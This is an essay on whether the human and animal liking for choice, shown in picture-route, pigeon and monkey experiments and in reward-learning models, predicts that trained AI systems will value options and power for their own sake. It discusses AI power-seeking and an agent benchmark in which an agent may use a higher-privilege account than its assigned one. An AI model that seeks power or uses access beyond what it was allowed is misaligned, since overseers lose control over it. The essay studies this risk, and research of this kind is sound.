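# What human and animal option-seeking implies for the motivations of trained AI systems

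## The inference from brains to AI systems, and what would test it

People and some other animals like having a choice, even when it cannot get them a better outcome. This matters for AI safety because many AI systems, like animals, learn from reward. A system that came to value options and control for their own sake might keep acquiring them when its task gave it no reason to.

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 58 people that found this preference even when choosing brought no benefit. Each person began every trial by picking one of two routes. On the free route, they chose between two pictures on a screen. On the other, the computer always picked the same picture for them. In the simplest rounds, the computer's picture always gave a reward, while one of the two pictures on the free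 route always did and the other never did. Everyone had practised both routes beforehand. People who chose for themselves therefore gained nothing and risked picking the wrong picture, but they still took the free route in 66 percent of trials. Some did pick the wrong picture, so the free route gave a reward 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the computer's route.

### Options as a means and options as an end

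Option-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps available choices, resources or control. Much of it is instrumental, meaning that the agent wants an option because it may help reach some other goal. For example, a traveller may pay extra for a refundable ticket because their plans could change. Machines can seek options for the same reason. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. An agent that plans well would therefore usually seek power in those environments, even if it did not value power for its own sake.

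Intrinsic option-seeking is option-seeking that persists after the learner has had every chance to find that the options are useless or not worth what it gives up for them. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) illustrate the general contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation with two students, one who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting and one who does it to get a good grade. An observer who sees only the homework cannot tell them apart without taking the grade away and then waiting, since the second student might carry on for a while out of habit.

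Machine-learning researchers also use the term "intrinsic motivation" for a bonus that a programmer adds to an agent's reward, for example to make it explore. The worry about trained AI systems is that they might develop a preference for having options that nobody programmed into them.

After the benefit of choosing is removed, how long the test continues matters as much as the removal itself. Curiosity, exploration and a liking for variety can all lead people to choose for themselves, but Munuera and colleagues point out that people with these motives use choice as a means, so the preference should decline once nothing remains to discover. In their simplest rounds, the preference stayed level from the first test trial to the last, which is evidence against curiosity. It is weaker evidence against habit, because a loss of about one reward in ninety gives people little reason to change, and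 a short experiment may not undo a habit learned over a lifetime in which choosing for oneself usually brought rewards. During the experiment, a slowly fading habit would look the same as a liking for choice itself. A better test would run longer and have people give up more rewards to choose.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a related check in its tests of language-model agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks with software tools. In one of the seven tasks, the agent must submit a computing job before a deadline and can take a shortcut by using an account with higher privileges than its assigned one. Each task has a version in which the shortcut is permitted and useful, and a matched version in which it is permitted but useless. The second version is a no-incentive control, meaning that an extra option, resource or permission is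 allowed but cannot help with the task. An agent that takes the shortcut only when it helps is behaving instrumentally. If it takes the shortcut in both versions, usefulness cannot be the whole explanation. The agent may value the access, or it may be following a habit it has had no chance to unlearn, and a single short episode cannot show which. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that ambiguous instructions and learned associations can also produce the same action.

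The pseudonymous writer gwern doubted that the distinction matters at all in a comment on *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, an essay in which the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training might give AI agents a desire for power for its own sake. Gwern compared an agent that buys a little spare computing power "to be safe" to a person who buys insurance, which usually doesn't help but sometimes does. Gwern added that every agent must at some level stop deliberating and act, and that a muscle that contracts on command still serves a purpose. According to another reader's paraphrase, Turner replied that the desire belongs to the whole agent, not to the small circuits that carry it out, and that such an agent seeks power without any larger plan.

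Defining the taste by its persistence avoids part of this dispute, because anyone can observe persistence, whatever goes on inside the agent. For example, a person stops buying insurance after learning that the insurer never pays out, and we can see whether an agent keeps buying.

### How reward shapes a learner

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward, a number that scores what the learner has just done. At each step the learner is in some situation, acts, receives a reward, and ends up in a new situation. Its policy selects its actions. The value of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less.

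Reward and value can come apart. A bell that always sounds before food feeds nobody, yet it acquires value because of what follows it. The learning runs on reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

If an animal expects 0.5 units of food after the bell and gets 1, the error is +0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the bell's value rises to 0.55. Over many repetitions, the value approaches 1 and the error shrinks towards zero. If the food then stops coming, the errors turn negative and the value falls again. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes this two-way correction as central to the standard model. The correction also makes intrinsic option-seeking puzzling, because a learner of this kind ought to lower the value it assigns to useless options, provided that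 it keeps trying them and records the results accurately.

Many artificial learners have both a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. A critic that overrates a situation can therefore make the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to that situation.

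Brains appear to use a similar signal. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, respond strongly when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond when it is fully predicted, and become less active when it is worse than predicted. Such signals can drive learning within a lifetime, but something must first determine what counts as a reward. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that innate drives determine this, for example by making pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that all other human desires grow directly or indirectly from them. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises the proposal as two interacting systems, one that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that supplies the goals and reward signals. On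 this view, an animal's basic drives come from evolution, and it learns how to satisfy them during its life.

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes the stages in which a language model, a program that generates text, learns. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which gives it most of its knowledge and general ability. Next it imitates a much smaller set of examples of good answers. After that, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and training favours those that score well. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. For models that act as agents, the attempts can be long chains of actions. In *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, the model learned from interaction with real and synthetic environments. Reward has a limited role because reinforcement learning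 reshapes attempts that a model already makes and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses, cannot reinforce one it never makes.

Several details complicate any comparison with brains. PPO, a widely used training method, typically pairs the policy with a critic, but the newer GRPO has no critic, as *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It instead compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to match the experts' behaviour. That final step is a form of imitation, so the model that people use received much of the effect of reward indirectly. A model could also pick up option-seeking before receiving any reward, because pretraining text comes largely from people, who like having choices.

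### Putting a number on options

To compare how much choice two situations offer, researchers need a measure that does not depend on any particular goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from a homely question: is it better to own a corkscrew or not? Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment captures this kind of preparedness by measuring how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Formally, it is the channel capacity from actions to later observations, the most information that the actions could carry to the agent's own senses:

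empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the later observation. I(A; S) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) over the actions, because empowerment concerns what the agent could do rather than what it will do.

When each action has one reliable result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. If an agent has four buttons that each light a different lamp, its empowerment is log₂(4) = 2 bits. If all four buttons light the same lamp, its empowerment is log₂(1) = 0 bits. It is also 0 if every button lights one of the four lamps at random, because although the agent sees plenty of variety, its choice of button doesn't affect which lamp lights.

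In the simplest rounds of the picture experiment, the free route offered two distinguishable results, or 1 bit of empowerment, while the computer's route offered only one, or 0 bits. The best payment was the same on both routes. An agent that maximised empowerment would have taken the free route every time, and an agent that cared only about money would have had a slight reason to avoid it.

Empowerment describes an agent's position, not its motive. A thief and a locksmith gain the same empowerment from the same set of keys. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, but they say that the work so far does not settle this. They also note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that lies in a position of low empowerment. This suggests testing an agent on a task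 that it can finish only by giving up most of its options. An agent that wants options only for the sake of the task should finish it, while one that also values options for their own sake may not.

### The inference in four premises

The case for expecting a taste for options in AI systems, on the strength of what people and animals do, needs four premises:

1. Brains that learn from reward value options intrinsically.
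2. Reward learning, and not a special inherited drive, explains why they do.
3. The training of AI systems shares the features of reward learning that produce this taste.
4. Training would not remove the taste once it had appeared.

If all four premises hold, we have reason to expect that AI systems trained by reward will value options for their own sake. If one fails, this argument no longer supports that conclusion, but others may. Turner's argument, for instance, starts from what training reinforces and doesn't depend on any premise about brains.

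Choice experiments on people and animals bear on premise 1. The most useful ones measure the free-choice premium, which is the reward a subject gives up to choose for itself even when choosing can't get it a better outcome. They must also show that the subjects knew the odds.

Models of learning and evolutionary theory conflict over premise 2. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) reviews theories, including empowerment, in which animals eat so that they can keep moving and exploring, rather than explore to find food. If animals innately have such an objective, their preference for choice reveals little about reward learning in general. A direct test is to give the same choice task to a simple artificial learner with no built-in preference for options. If it develops a free-choice premium anyway, reward learning is enough to produce one, although brains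 might still get theirs from another source. If the premium appears only after a programmer adds a bonus for choosing, the origin of that bonus remains unexplained.

Judging premise 3 requires some answer to premise 2, because the mechanism behind the taste for options determines which features of an AI system matter. If the taste comes from a critic that overrates free choices, then models trained without a critic lack the part responsible. If it comes from the way a learner credits outcomes to its own actions, models that learn from their own attempts might share it. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* likens brain-like AI to systems with a policy and a critic, but it describes a possible future design, not current language models. More direct evidence comes from agents that learn to play games and from language-model agents in no-incentive controls. With language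 models, researchers also have to rule out imitation of human writing.

Premise 4 depends mainly on how much reward a preference for options loses the agent during training. Prediction errors lower the value of whatever yields less reward than expected, so training can correct a preference that regularly loses reward, but one that loses almost none may survive. Calculations can show how much an agent loses through an option bonus, the extra weight it gives to having options beyond what they are worth for its task. Experiments can then expose agents to that loss for long enough to see whether they give up the preference.

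## Experiments on whether people and animals pay for choice

People gave up very little to choose in the simplest rounds of the picture experiment, so even a weak preference for choice could have persisted. To learn how much people value choosing, researchers have to increase the sacrifice until people stop making it, and rule out other reasons for taking the route that offers a choice.

### What people gave up to choose

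Munuera and colleagues tried to do both in three experiments using the same two-stage task. People pick a route and then a picture, but on the computer's route they must press the key for the picture the computer has marked. A green euro sign appears if the trial earns a reward. Participants usually practiced each route for 48 trials, with pictures they hadn't seen before. Nobody told them the odds of a reward, but they knew the odds would stay the same during the test.

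The first experiment included both the rounds with certain rewards and rounds with uncertain ones. In some of the uncertain rounds, every picture gave a reward half the time. In others, the computer's picture and the better free picture gave a reward 75 percent of the time, and the worse free picture 25 percent. People took the free route in 65 percent of trials when the best chance of a reward was 50 percent and in 62 percent when it was 75 percent, about the same as when the reward was certain. The average was 64 percent.

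Of the 58 people, 41 took the free route more than half the time. Munuera and colleagues fitted learning models to each person's choices and found that 16 people, or 28 percent, behaved like pessimists, judging the free route partly by its worst picture. Most of these 16 preferred to choose when all the pictures paid equally. They left more decisions to the computer as the gap in payoff between the two free pictures widened, and the most pessimistic avoided the free route even though they rarely or never picked the bad picture when they did choose.

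The second experiment measured the free-choice premium, with 36 new people. The better picture on the free route always paid off 75 percent of the time. The computer's picture paid off 75, 85 or 95 percent of the time, depending on the round, and people took the free route in 68, 49 and 39 percent of trials respectively. Munuera and colleagues estimate that the average person would be indifferent between the routes when the computer's picture paid off 88 percent of the time. The premium is then

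0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13 rewards per trial

or about 17 percent of what the free route could earn. The figure is approximate, since people were already evenly split at 85 percent.

When the computer's picture gave a reward 95 percent of the time, 32 of the 36 people still took the free route at least occasionally. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as a persistent appetite for choice, but careless people would do the same. The 68 percent is better evidence, because careless people with no taste for choosing would split evenly between two routes that gave equal rewards. The share of free choices also stayed level within each round, so people did not drift away from the free route as their losses grew. Those losses were modest, though, since someone who took the free route in 39 percent of trials and lost 0.20 rewards each time would lose about eight rewards in a hundred trials.

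They would also lose no definite amount of money. Participants were told beforehand that 10 of their 40 euros depended on performing all the trials correctly, but everyone received the full 40, and the euro signs on the screen did not add up to a payment. Munuera and colleagues think that paying people for each success could eliminate the preference in most or all of them. The 17 percent therefore measures what people give up when the reward is little more than a score, and it may be a poor guide to what they would do if they were paid for each success.

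### Other reasons to take the free route

The steady preference in the rounds with certain rewards counts against curiosity and exploration as explanations. The preference was just as steady when the best chance of a reward was 75 percent. When it was 50 percent, the preference began lower and then rose. Munuera and colleagues suggest that people were still learning the odds and sampling all the pictures, which would mean that exploration weakened the preference.

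Curiosity may still contribute to the preference for choosing when rewards are uncertain. Romero Verdugo, van Lieshout and colleagues found in *How does choice affect curiosity?* that people were more curious about the outcome of a lottery they had picked than of one picked for them. Choosing could therefore appeal partly because it makes the result more interesting. That can't explain why people also preferred to choose in the rounds with certain rewards, where they knew the result in advance.

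Another experiment found a different result when the reward was certain. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, Rost (2018) had college students pick keys for points over several days. The students wanted to choose when points were uncertain but stopped caring when points were guaranteed. The results may differ because these students had more time to learn that choosing was useless, or because the tasks were too different. Either way, it is not yet well established that people prefer to choose when the reward is certain, which is the hardest result to explain as a means to something else.

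A liking for variety is harder to rule out in the first two experiments. In the rounds with guaranteed rewards, most people picked the winning picture nearly every time, so they weren't using the variety available, but they might have liked having it. The third experiment, with the same 36 people as the second, addressed this by having the computer pick at random between two pictures. The computer's route now gave people plenty of variety, and they still took the free route in 69 percent of trials.

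People may also come to value something more because they chose it. Psychologists have found this effect when people chose between things they liked about equally. It could make the free route more attractive when both pictures bring the same reward, but hardly when one always brings a reward and the other never does, because that choice isn't close. *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks* (Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Leuthold, 2024) offers some evidence that people become attached to activities they choose. In its first experiment, people switched away from a small mental task 20.0 percent of the time after choosing it and 29.4 percent of the time after being assigned it. Part of that gap may arise without any change in how much people value the task, because they tend to choose the task they already prefer and then have less reason to leave it.

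Mistaken beliefs about the odds do not explain the premium either. In the second experiment, people estimated each picture's chance of a reward after every round. They put the better picture on the free route at 70 to 73 percent, close to the true 75, and the worse one at about 35 percent, when the truth was 25, so they did not think the two were equally good. They did rate the highest chances somewhat too low, which would have made the computer's best rounds seem less rewarding than they were. By their own estimates, the premium may therefore have been less than 17 percent.

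None of the three experiments separates a liking for choice from a dislike of being told what to do. On the computer's route, people had to press the key for the marked picture, and the other key did nothing. Someone who found this irritating would take the free route just as often as someone who enjoyed choosing.

### Whether people wanted control

The third experiment also tested whether people wanted choice for the control it gave them. In some rounds, on both routes, the computer swapped the selected picture for the other one in 15 or 30 percent of trials. Every picture gave a reward 75 percent of the time, so the swaps reduced people's control over which picture they got without changing their expected winnings.

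Empowerment gives a measure of the loss. If q is the chance of a swap, a person's empowerment over the final picture on the free route is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This measure of control is 1 bit with no swaps, about 0.39 bits at 15 percent swaps and 0.12 bits at 30 percent. On the computer's route it is always 0. If people had valued the free route in proportion to this kind of control, the route should have lost most of its appeal. Instead, the share of free choices fell by 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

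An analysis of consecutive trials gave some support to the control explanation. As swaps became more common, people who had just taken the computer's route were less likely to return to the free route, but those who had just taken the free route were as likely as before to choose it again. On the free route, when people got the picture they had picked, their next pick depended on whether they had won. After a swap, they tended to repeat their pick whether they had won or not. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an effort to keep control, but they also mention a simpler possibility, that people learn only from results they caused.

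The 2022 preprint of this work was titled *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*. In the published paper, the claim is only that choice seeking "may be associated with the desire for control". This weaker claim fits the third experiment better, because people liked making the selection even when it had little influence on which picture they got.

### Rats, pigeons and monkeys

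The two-stage design goes back to work on rats. *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Voss and Homzie (1970) gave rats a maze with a direct path and a path that offered a choice of routes. Both led to the same outcome, and the rats selected the path with the choice.

Animals can't report what attracts them, and a place with more choice usually has more of other things too. *Freedom and knowledge* (Catania, 1975) found that pigeons preferred two lit keys to one, but the birds might have liked the extra light rather than the choice. *Choosing to Choose* (Goldsmith, 2013) got the same result with hens, using one or two keys.

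*Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* (Catania and Sagvolden, 1980) removed several of these differences. The chamber had two white keys below four coloured keys. Pecking either white key occasionally gave the pigeon access to the upper keys, where green keys produced food after a fixed interval and red keys never did. One white key led to three green keys and one red, and the other led to one green and three red. Both sets had four lit keys in two colours, and a single green key was enough to get the food, so the extra green keys added choice but no extra food. The pigeons consistently pecked more at the white key that led to three green keys. However, that set also contained more of the colour that went with food, and the pigeons might have worked to see it.

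Pigeons can also prefer not to choose. In *Escape from Freedom*, Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981) gave them two paths. One led only to a delayed meal of 4 seconds' access to food, and the other let them choose between that meal and a smaller, immediate one. When the researchers cut the immediate meal to a quarter of a second, the birds began to choose the delayed meal over it. They still strongly preferred the path without the choice, and differences in the food they obtained did not explain why. Munuera's pessimists behaved similarly.

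The monkey experiments come closest to isolating the act of choosing. Perdue and colleagues tested six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys on sets of four computer tasks, such as chasing a moving circle with a cursor or matching a picture from memory. Each correct trial earned a food pellet. Before each set, the monkey picked one of two icons. One icon let the monkey choose the order of the tasks. With the other, the computer set the order, either at random or by repeating the order the monkey had last chosen. The tasks and the pellets available were the same whichever icon the monkey picked.

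At first, no monkey preferred choosing the task order to having the computer repeat the order that monkey had last chosen, and five showed no preference even after more than 400 choices between the same two icons. When the computer instead assigned a random order, six of the eleven monkeys came to prefer choosing after similarly long experience. By the third pair of icons, all eleven did, picking the choice icon between 67 and 99 percent of the time. But Perdue and colleagues acknowledge that a monkey that sets its own order can do the quick tasks first and get its pellets sooner, so choosing may have been useful here.

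They then repeated the stricter comparison. With the third pair of icons, four of the five rhesus monkeys preferred choosing to having their own earlier order repeated, and they picked it 55 to 64 percent of the time. None of the five capuchins still in the experiment showed this preference. The review *Choice, control, and animal welfare* reports that monkeys kept their preference in this comparison, but only some of them did.

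Perdue and colleagues also write that no monkey preferred the repeated order, but their statistical test could detect only a preference for choosing. In the stricter comparison, with the first pair of icons, a capuchin called Logan picked the choice icon 23 percent of the time and another called Nala picked it 37 percent of the time. Each made roughly 480 decisions, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. They may have liked the look of one icon, and such preferences could also explain some of the positive results. The unanimous preference for choosing over a random order is harder to explain this way, but in that comparison choosing could bring food sooner.

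Evidence from great apes is limited. Ritvo offered three orangutans a choice between free and forced routes on a touchscreen, with the same food at the end of each. All three favoured the free route at first, but their preferences varied in two control conditions.

### Paying to stop options from disappearing

People also spend time and money to keep options they may never use. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, studied this with a computer game that had three doors, each leading to a room where every mouse click earned a small random sum. Players had 100 clicks, and switching rooms used one click and earned nothing. For half the players, the doors to the other two rooms shrank with each click, and any door they ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

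All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, so the most profitable strategy was to enter one room and stay. Among 157 players, those whose doors stayed open switched rooms 7.5 times on average and gave up 8 percent of the possible profit. Those whose doors could disappear switched 16.7 times and gave up 14 percent. Some of this switching was reasonable, since players had to find out what the rooms paid.

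A second experiment, with 105 players and 50 clicks, reduced that uncertainty. Some players had a full practice game first, and others were told in the instructions that all three rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched rooms less than players with no information, but the threat of disappearing doors increased switching by a similar amount in every group. Players under threat were also more likely to enter another room, click once and go back, which used three clicks and taught them almost nothing.

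A third experiment charged some players 3 cents per switch on top of the lost click. The threat still raised the average number of switches from 5.4 to 13.3. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of switching, but they list an average payoff of 10 cents a click for this experiment, so the charge would have raised the cost by less than a third. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether people keep paying when the price rises.

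The fourth experiment tested whether players switch rooms because they want the flexibility to return later. If they do, they should switch less when they can always get a lost room back. Shin and Ariely gave some players a button that restored a vanished door, at a cost of 0, 6 or 30 cents. With the free button, losing a door made no practical difference, but players still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 times when doors never disappeared and 12.8 times when they disappeared for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that players were mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of a loss, and that a wish for flexibility mattered less.

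This matters because someone who wants flexibility has a reason to gain new options as well as protect old ones, while someone who hates to see options disappear may protect the ones they have and never look for more. Capuchins behave somewhat like the players. In an experiment by Perdue and Brown, summarised in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, the icon that a monkey did not choose shrank until it vanished, and the monkeys periodically picked their less preferred icon to keep it on the screen.

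### The brain before a choice

If people like choosing, they should also like learning that a choice is coming. Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, showed people cues that signaled whether they would get to choose. People reported liking the cues for choice more. Brain scans also showed greater activity while they waited for a choice, particularly in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in emotion and motivation.

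The original design did not cleanly separate waiting for a choice from receiving the reward. In *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019) put a variable delay between the two and scanned 122 people. The striatum was again more active when people expected to choose, and 93 percent of participants said they preferred the trials in which they chose.

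That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. One card in the game gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and people had to learn which was which. On the no-choice trials, the computer copied each person's earlier picks to keep the rewards similar, but the median person earned only about 62 percent as many points on those trials as on the others. Romaniuk and colleagues adjusted their analysis of the scans for this gap, but not the participants' stated preference, so many participants may simply have liked the trials that earned them more points.

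The scans are good evidence that people value the prospect of choosing. But even if the rewards were equal, activity in the striatum would not show whether that value is learned or inborn, because a learned signal, such as a bell before food, can produce a similar response.

### A lifetime in which choosing helped

The same uncertainty affects every experiment on people and animals, because choosing has usually helped the subjects before they reach the laboratory. Munuera's participants were about 30 years old on average and spent only a few hundred trials in a setting where choosing did not help. The monkeys had an even more specific history, since they had all previously chosen the order of their tasks in the same computer program.

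Catania and Sagvolden suggested two possible explanations for their pigeons' preference. The birds might have learned that whatever they want at the moment is more often available when they can choose. Or evolution might have favoured birds that preferred to choose, regardless of their own experience. For people, *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* combines the two explanations. It proposes that choice is inherently appealing and that good results from our own actions then strengthen that appeal.

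Recent experience can shift preferences between free and forced choice. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, Ono (2004) found that pigeons picked whichever side they had not seen lately, and that this mattered more than whether the side offered a free or a forced choice. To separate an inborn preference for choice from a learned one, researchers would need animals that had never been rewarded for choosing. To rule out an old habit, they would need a longer test in which subjects could lose rewards they cared about.

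## How reward learning can make choice look valuable, in brains and in machines

A simulated learner starts with no history of choosing, so researchers can use it to test whether reward learning alone can produce a liking for choice. They have described several ways this could happen. The learner may learn more from a success when it chose freely, it may overestimate the best of several uncertain options, or choosing may become rewarding because reward has so often followed it.

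### Learning more from successes one has chosen

*A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* (Cockburn, Collins and Frank, 2014) compared options that people had chosen with equally good options that they had not. According to Brown University (2014), 80 people played a game with Japanese characters, each with a fixed chance, between 20 and 80 percent, of winning a point rather than losing one. With one set of six characters, people picked one from each pair they saw. With a second set of six, the computer marked the character they had to take. Afterwards, they saw pairs of characters and picked the one they thought more likely to win.

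The forced trials copied the free ones, so each character in the forced set had the same history as its match in the free set. A simple learner would value the two equally. People preferred the character they had chosen freely, but only for the three characters that won more often than they lost. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2014), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, point out that this design avoids a problem in earlier experiments, where people might have picked an item because they already liked it slightly better.

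Cockburn and colleagues explain the preference as a side effect of how the brain assigns credit. Dopamine spreads widely through the striatum, but it should strengthen only the connections that produced the rewarded action. In their model, the region that releases a chosen action also reduces inhibition of the dopamine neurons, so an unexpected reward produces a stronger signal than usual after a free choice, but not after a forced one. The signal strengthens a "go" pathway, which promotes the action, and weakens a "no-go" pathway, which suppresses it.

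A simplified version shows what this does to learned values. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let p be the chance of a win. If a is the learning rate after a win and b the learning rate after a loss, a win raises the value V by a(1 − V) and a loss lowers it by bV. V stops drifting when these changes balance on average:

p·a·(1 − V) = (1 − p)·b·V

V = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

With equal learning rates, V equals p, the true chance of a win. With p = 0.5, a = 0.2 for wins and b = 0.1 for losses, V is 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67. More data does not correct this overestimate, because each new win still gets twice the weight of a loss. A forced option with the same odds and both rates at 0.1 settles at 0.5. The learner could therefore keep overvaluing its own choices however much experience it gets, even if nobody programmed it to like choosing.

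The formula can also reproduce the premium in the picture experiment. If wins counted about 2.4 times as much as losses on the free route, a picture that paid off 75 percent of the time would be worth 0.88, the point at which Munuera's participants were indifferent between the routes. When asked, though, they estimated that the picture paid off only 70 to 73 percent of the time. Either the values that guide people's choices differ from the beliefs they report, or the premium has another source.

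The simple formula is less accurate about which options the bias favours. With learning rates of 0.2 and 0.1, it overvalues an option that wins 20 percent of the time by 0.13 and one that wins 80 percent of the time by 0.09, but participants in Cockburn and colleagues' study showed no bias towards options that mostly lost. The study's full model, which has separate go and no-go pathways, matches the observed pattern. The simple formula therefore helps explain why feedback fails to remove the bias, but it is not useful for predicting where the bias will be largest.

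Genetic evidence connects the effect to the striatum. Cockburn and colleagues tested their participants for variants of DARPP-32, a gene that affects how strongly striatal cells respond to dopamine. In people with one variant, the preference for chosen characters was strongest when those characters won 80 percent of the time, and it weakened as the odds fell. In the other participants, it was strongest at 60 percent and weakened as the odds rose. Changing the balance between go and no-go learning in simulations produced the same difference.

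That does not show that free choice amplifies the dopamine signal itself. Niv and colleagues note that the genetic difference probably does not affect the amplification, and that people may pay more attention when earning a reward depends on choosing well. More attention would strengthen learning at a different point in the circuit and produce the same behaviour. They also consider whether the bias arises because people's valuations fluctuate randomly and people tend to choose an option when they happen to value it highly. That should produce the largest bias for poor options, but Cockburn and colleagues found the opposite.

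Later behavioural evidence fits either amplification or attention. In two of Mittelstädt and colleagues' experiments, a reward influenced which task people picked next more when they had freely chosen the rewarded task than when they had been assigned it.

Cockburn's participants preferred things they had chosen, but the experiment did not test whether they preferred having a choice, because it did not offer them one route with a choice and another without. The first preference can lead to the second if the learner values a route by what it expects to find there. An inflated value for the chosen picture then makes the route that offers a choice look better.

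### The best of several uncertain options

A learner can overvalue choice even if it treats wins and losses alike. Q-learning, a standard method in machine learning, keeps an estimate, called Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action it makes this update:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Taking the highest Q tends to overestimate value, because estimates contain errors and the highest of several is more likely to be one that is too high. Researchers call this maximization bias.

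Suppose several options each give a reward of 1 half the time, and a learner tries each one ten times and averages the results. Each average is correct in expectation but typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.16. The higher of two such averages has an expected value of about 0.59, and the highest of four about 0.66. If a route offers only one of these options, the learner's estimate for it is 0.5 on average. A learner that judges each route by its highest average will therefore tend to overrate routes with more options, even though all the options are equally good.

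*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) shows this in a small simulation. An agent first chooses between going right, which ends the game, and going left, which leads to one of several situations where it can act again. Neither first move brings any reward. Early in training with Q-learning, the agent usually goes left. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that an overestimate also raises the values of the situations that lead to it, so the error can spread back to much earlier decisions.

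This bias shrinks with data, unlike the bias from unequal learning rates. After a thousand tries of each option, the expected maximum of the two averages falls from 0.59 to about 0.51. But the bias shrinks only if the learner gives each new result less weight as results accumulate. A learner that keeps trying both options with a constant learning rate of 0.1 never averages out the noise, and its expected maximum stays near 0.56.

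Double Q-learning reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates built from separate experience. The learner uses one set to select the best option and the other to estimate its value. A lucky run in the first set is unlikely to recur in the second, so the learner values two equal options at 0.5 on average. For neural networks, programmers often use Double DQN, a version that takes less computation because the second set is an older copy of the first. The copies share many of their errors, so this removes only part of the bias.

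Double Q-learning can also overcorrect, and it tends to underestimate values (*Maxmin Q-learning*, 2020). If one option is worth 0.6 and the other 0.5, a learner that has tried each ten times will select the worse one about a third of the time and value the pair at about 0.57, slightly undervaluing the choice. Whether an artificial learner of this type leans towards options or away from them can therefore depend on a programming detail.

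### When the reward is certain

Amplified learning from wins and maximization bias can make choice look valuable only when rewards are uncertain. When p = 1, the formula gives a / a, or 1, whatever the learning rates. Maximization bias also disappears, because one picture always gives a reward and the other never does, so the estimates have no noise and the higher one is exactly 1. The computer's picture is also worth 1. Both mechanisms therefore predict no premium on choice, yet people in the picture experiment took the free route 66 percent of the time.

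Amplification could still give the free route an early advantage, since a higher learning rate makes the value rise faster. Starting from 0, ten wins raise the value to 0.89 with a learning rate of 0.2 and to 0.65 with a rate of 0.1. But after 48 wins the values are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.99. People had practised each route for 48 trials before the test, and their preference then stayed level, although it should have been fading if this early advantage had caused it.

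Munuera and colleagues fitted Q-learning models to people's choices. The models needed a fixed bonus for every reward earned by choosing freely, even when they could give weight to the worst option as well as the best, and the bonus itself remains unexplained.

The students in Rost's experiment lost interest in choosing once points were guaranteed, as both mechanisms predict. If their result is typical, reward learning may explain most of the extra value people place on choosing, but if the picture experiment is typical, something besides reward learning is needed to explain it.

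### Choosing as a learned reward

Conditioned value is one possible explanation, because it can come from experience outside the experiment. A cue that regularly precedes reward can become rewarding itself. According to *On the origin of the reward function*, the learner first attaches value to the cue, such as a bell that sounds before food, and later counts that value as part of the reward when it makes decisions. Parkinson and colleagues found that rats kept choosing a cue even after the food it had signalled lost its appeal.

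Choosing may work like such a cue, because people have usually ended up with something they like better when they chose for themselves than they would have if others had chosen for them. If choosing has gained a value of 0.05 in this way, a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1.05 on the free route and 1 on the computer's route. Unlike amplification and maximization bias, conditioned value therefore predicts a premium when the reward is guaranteed.

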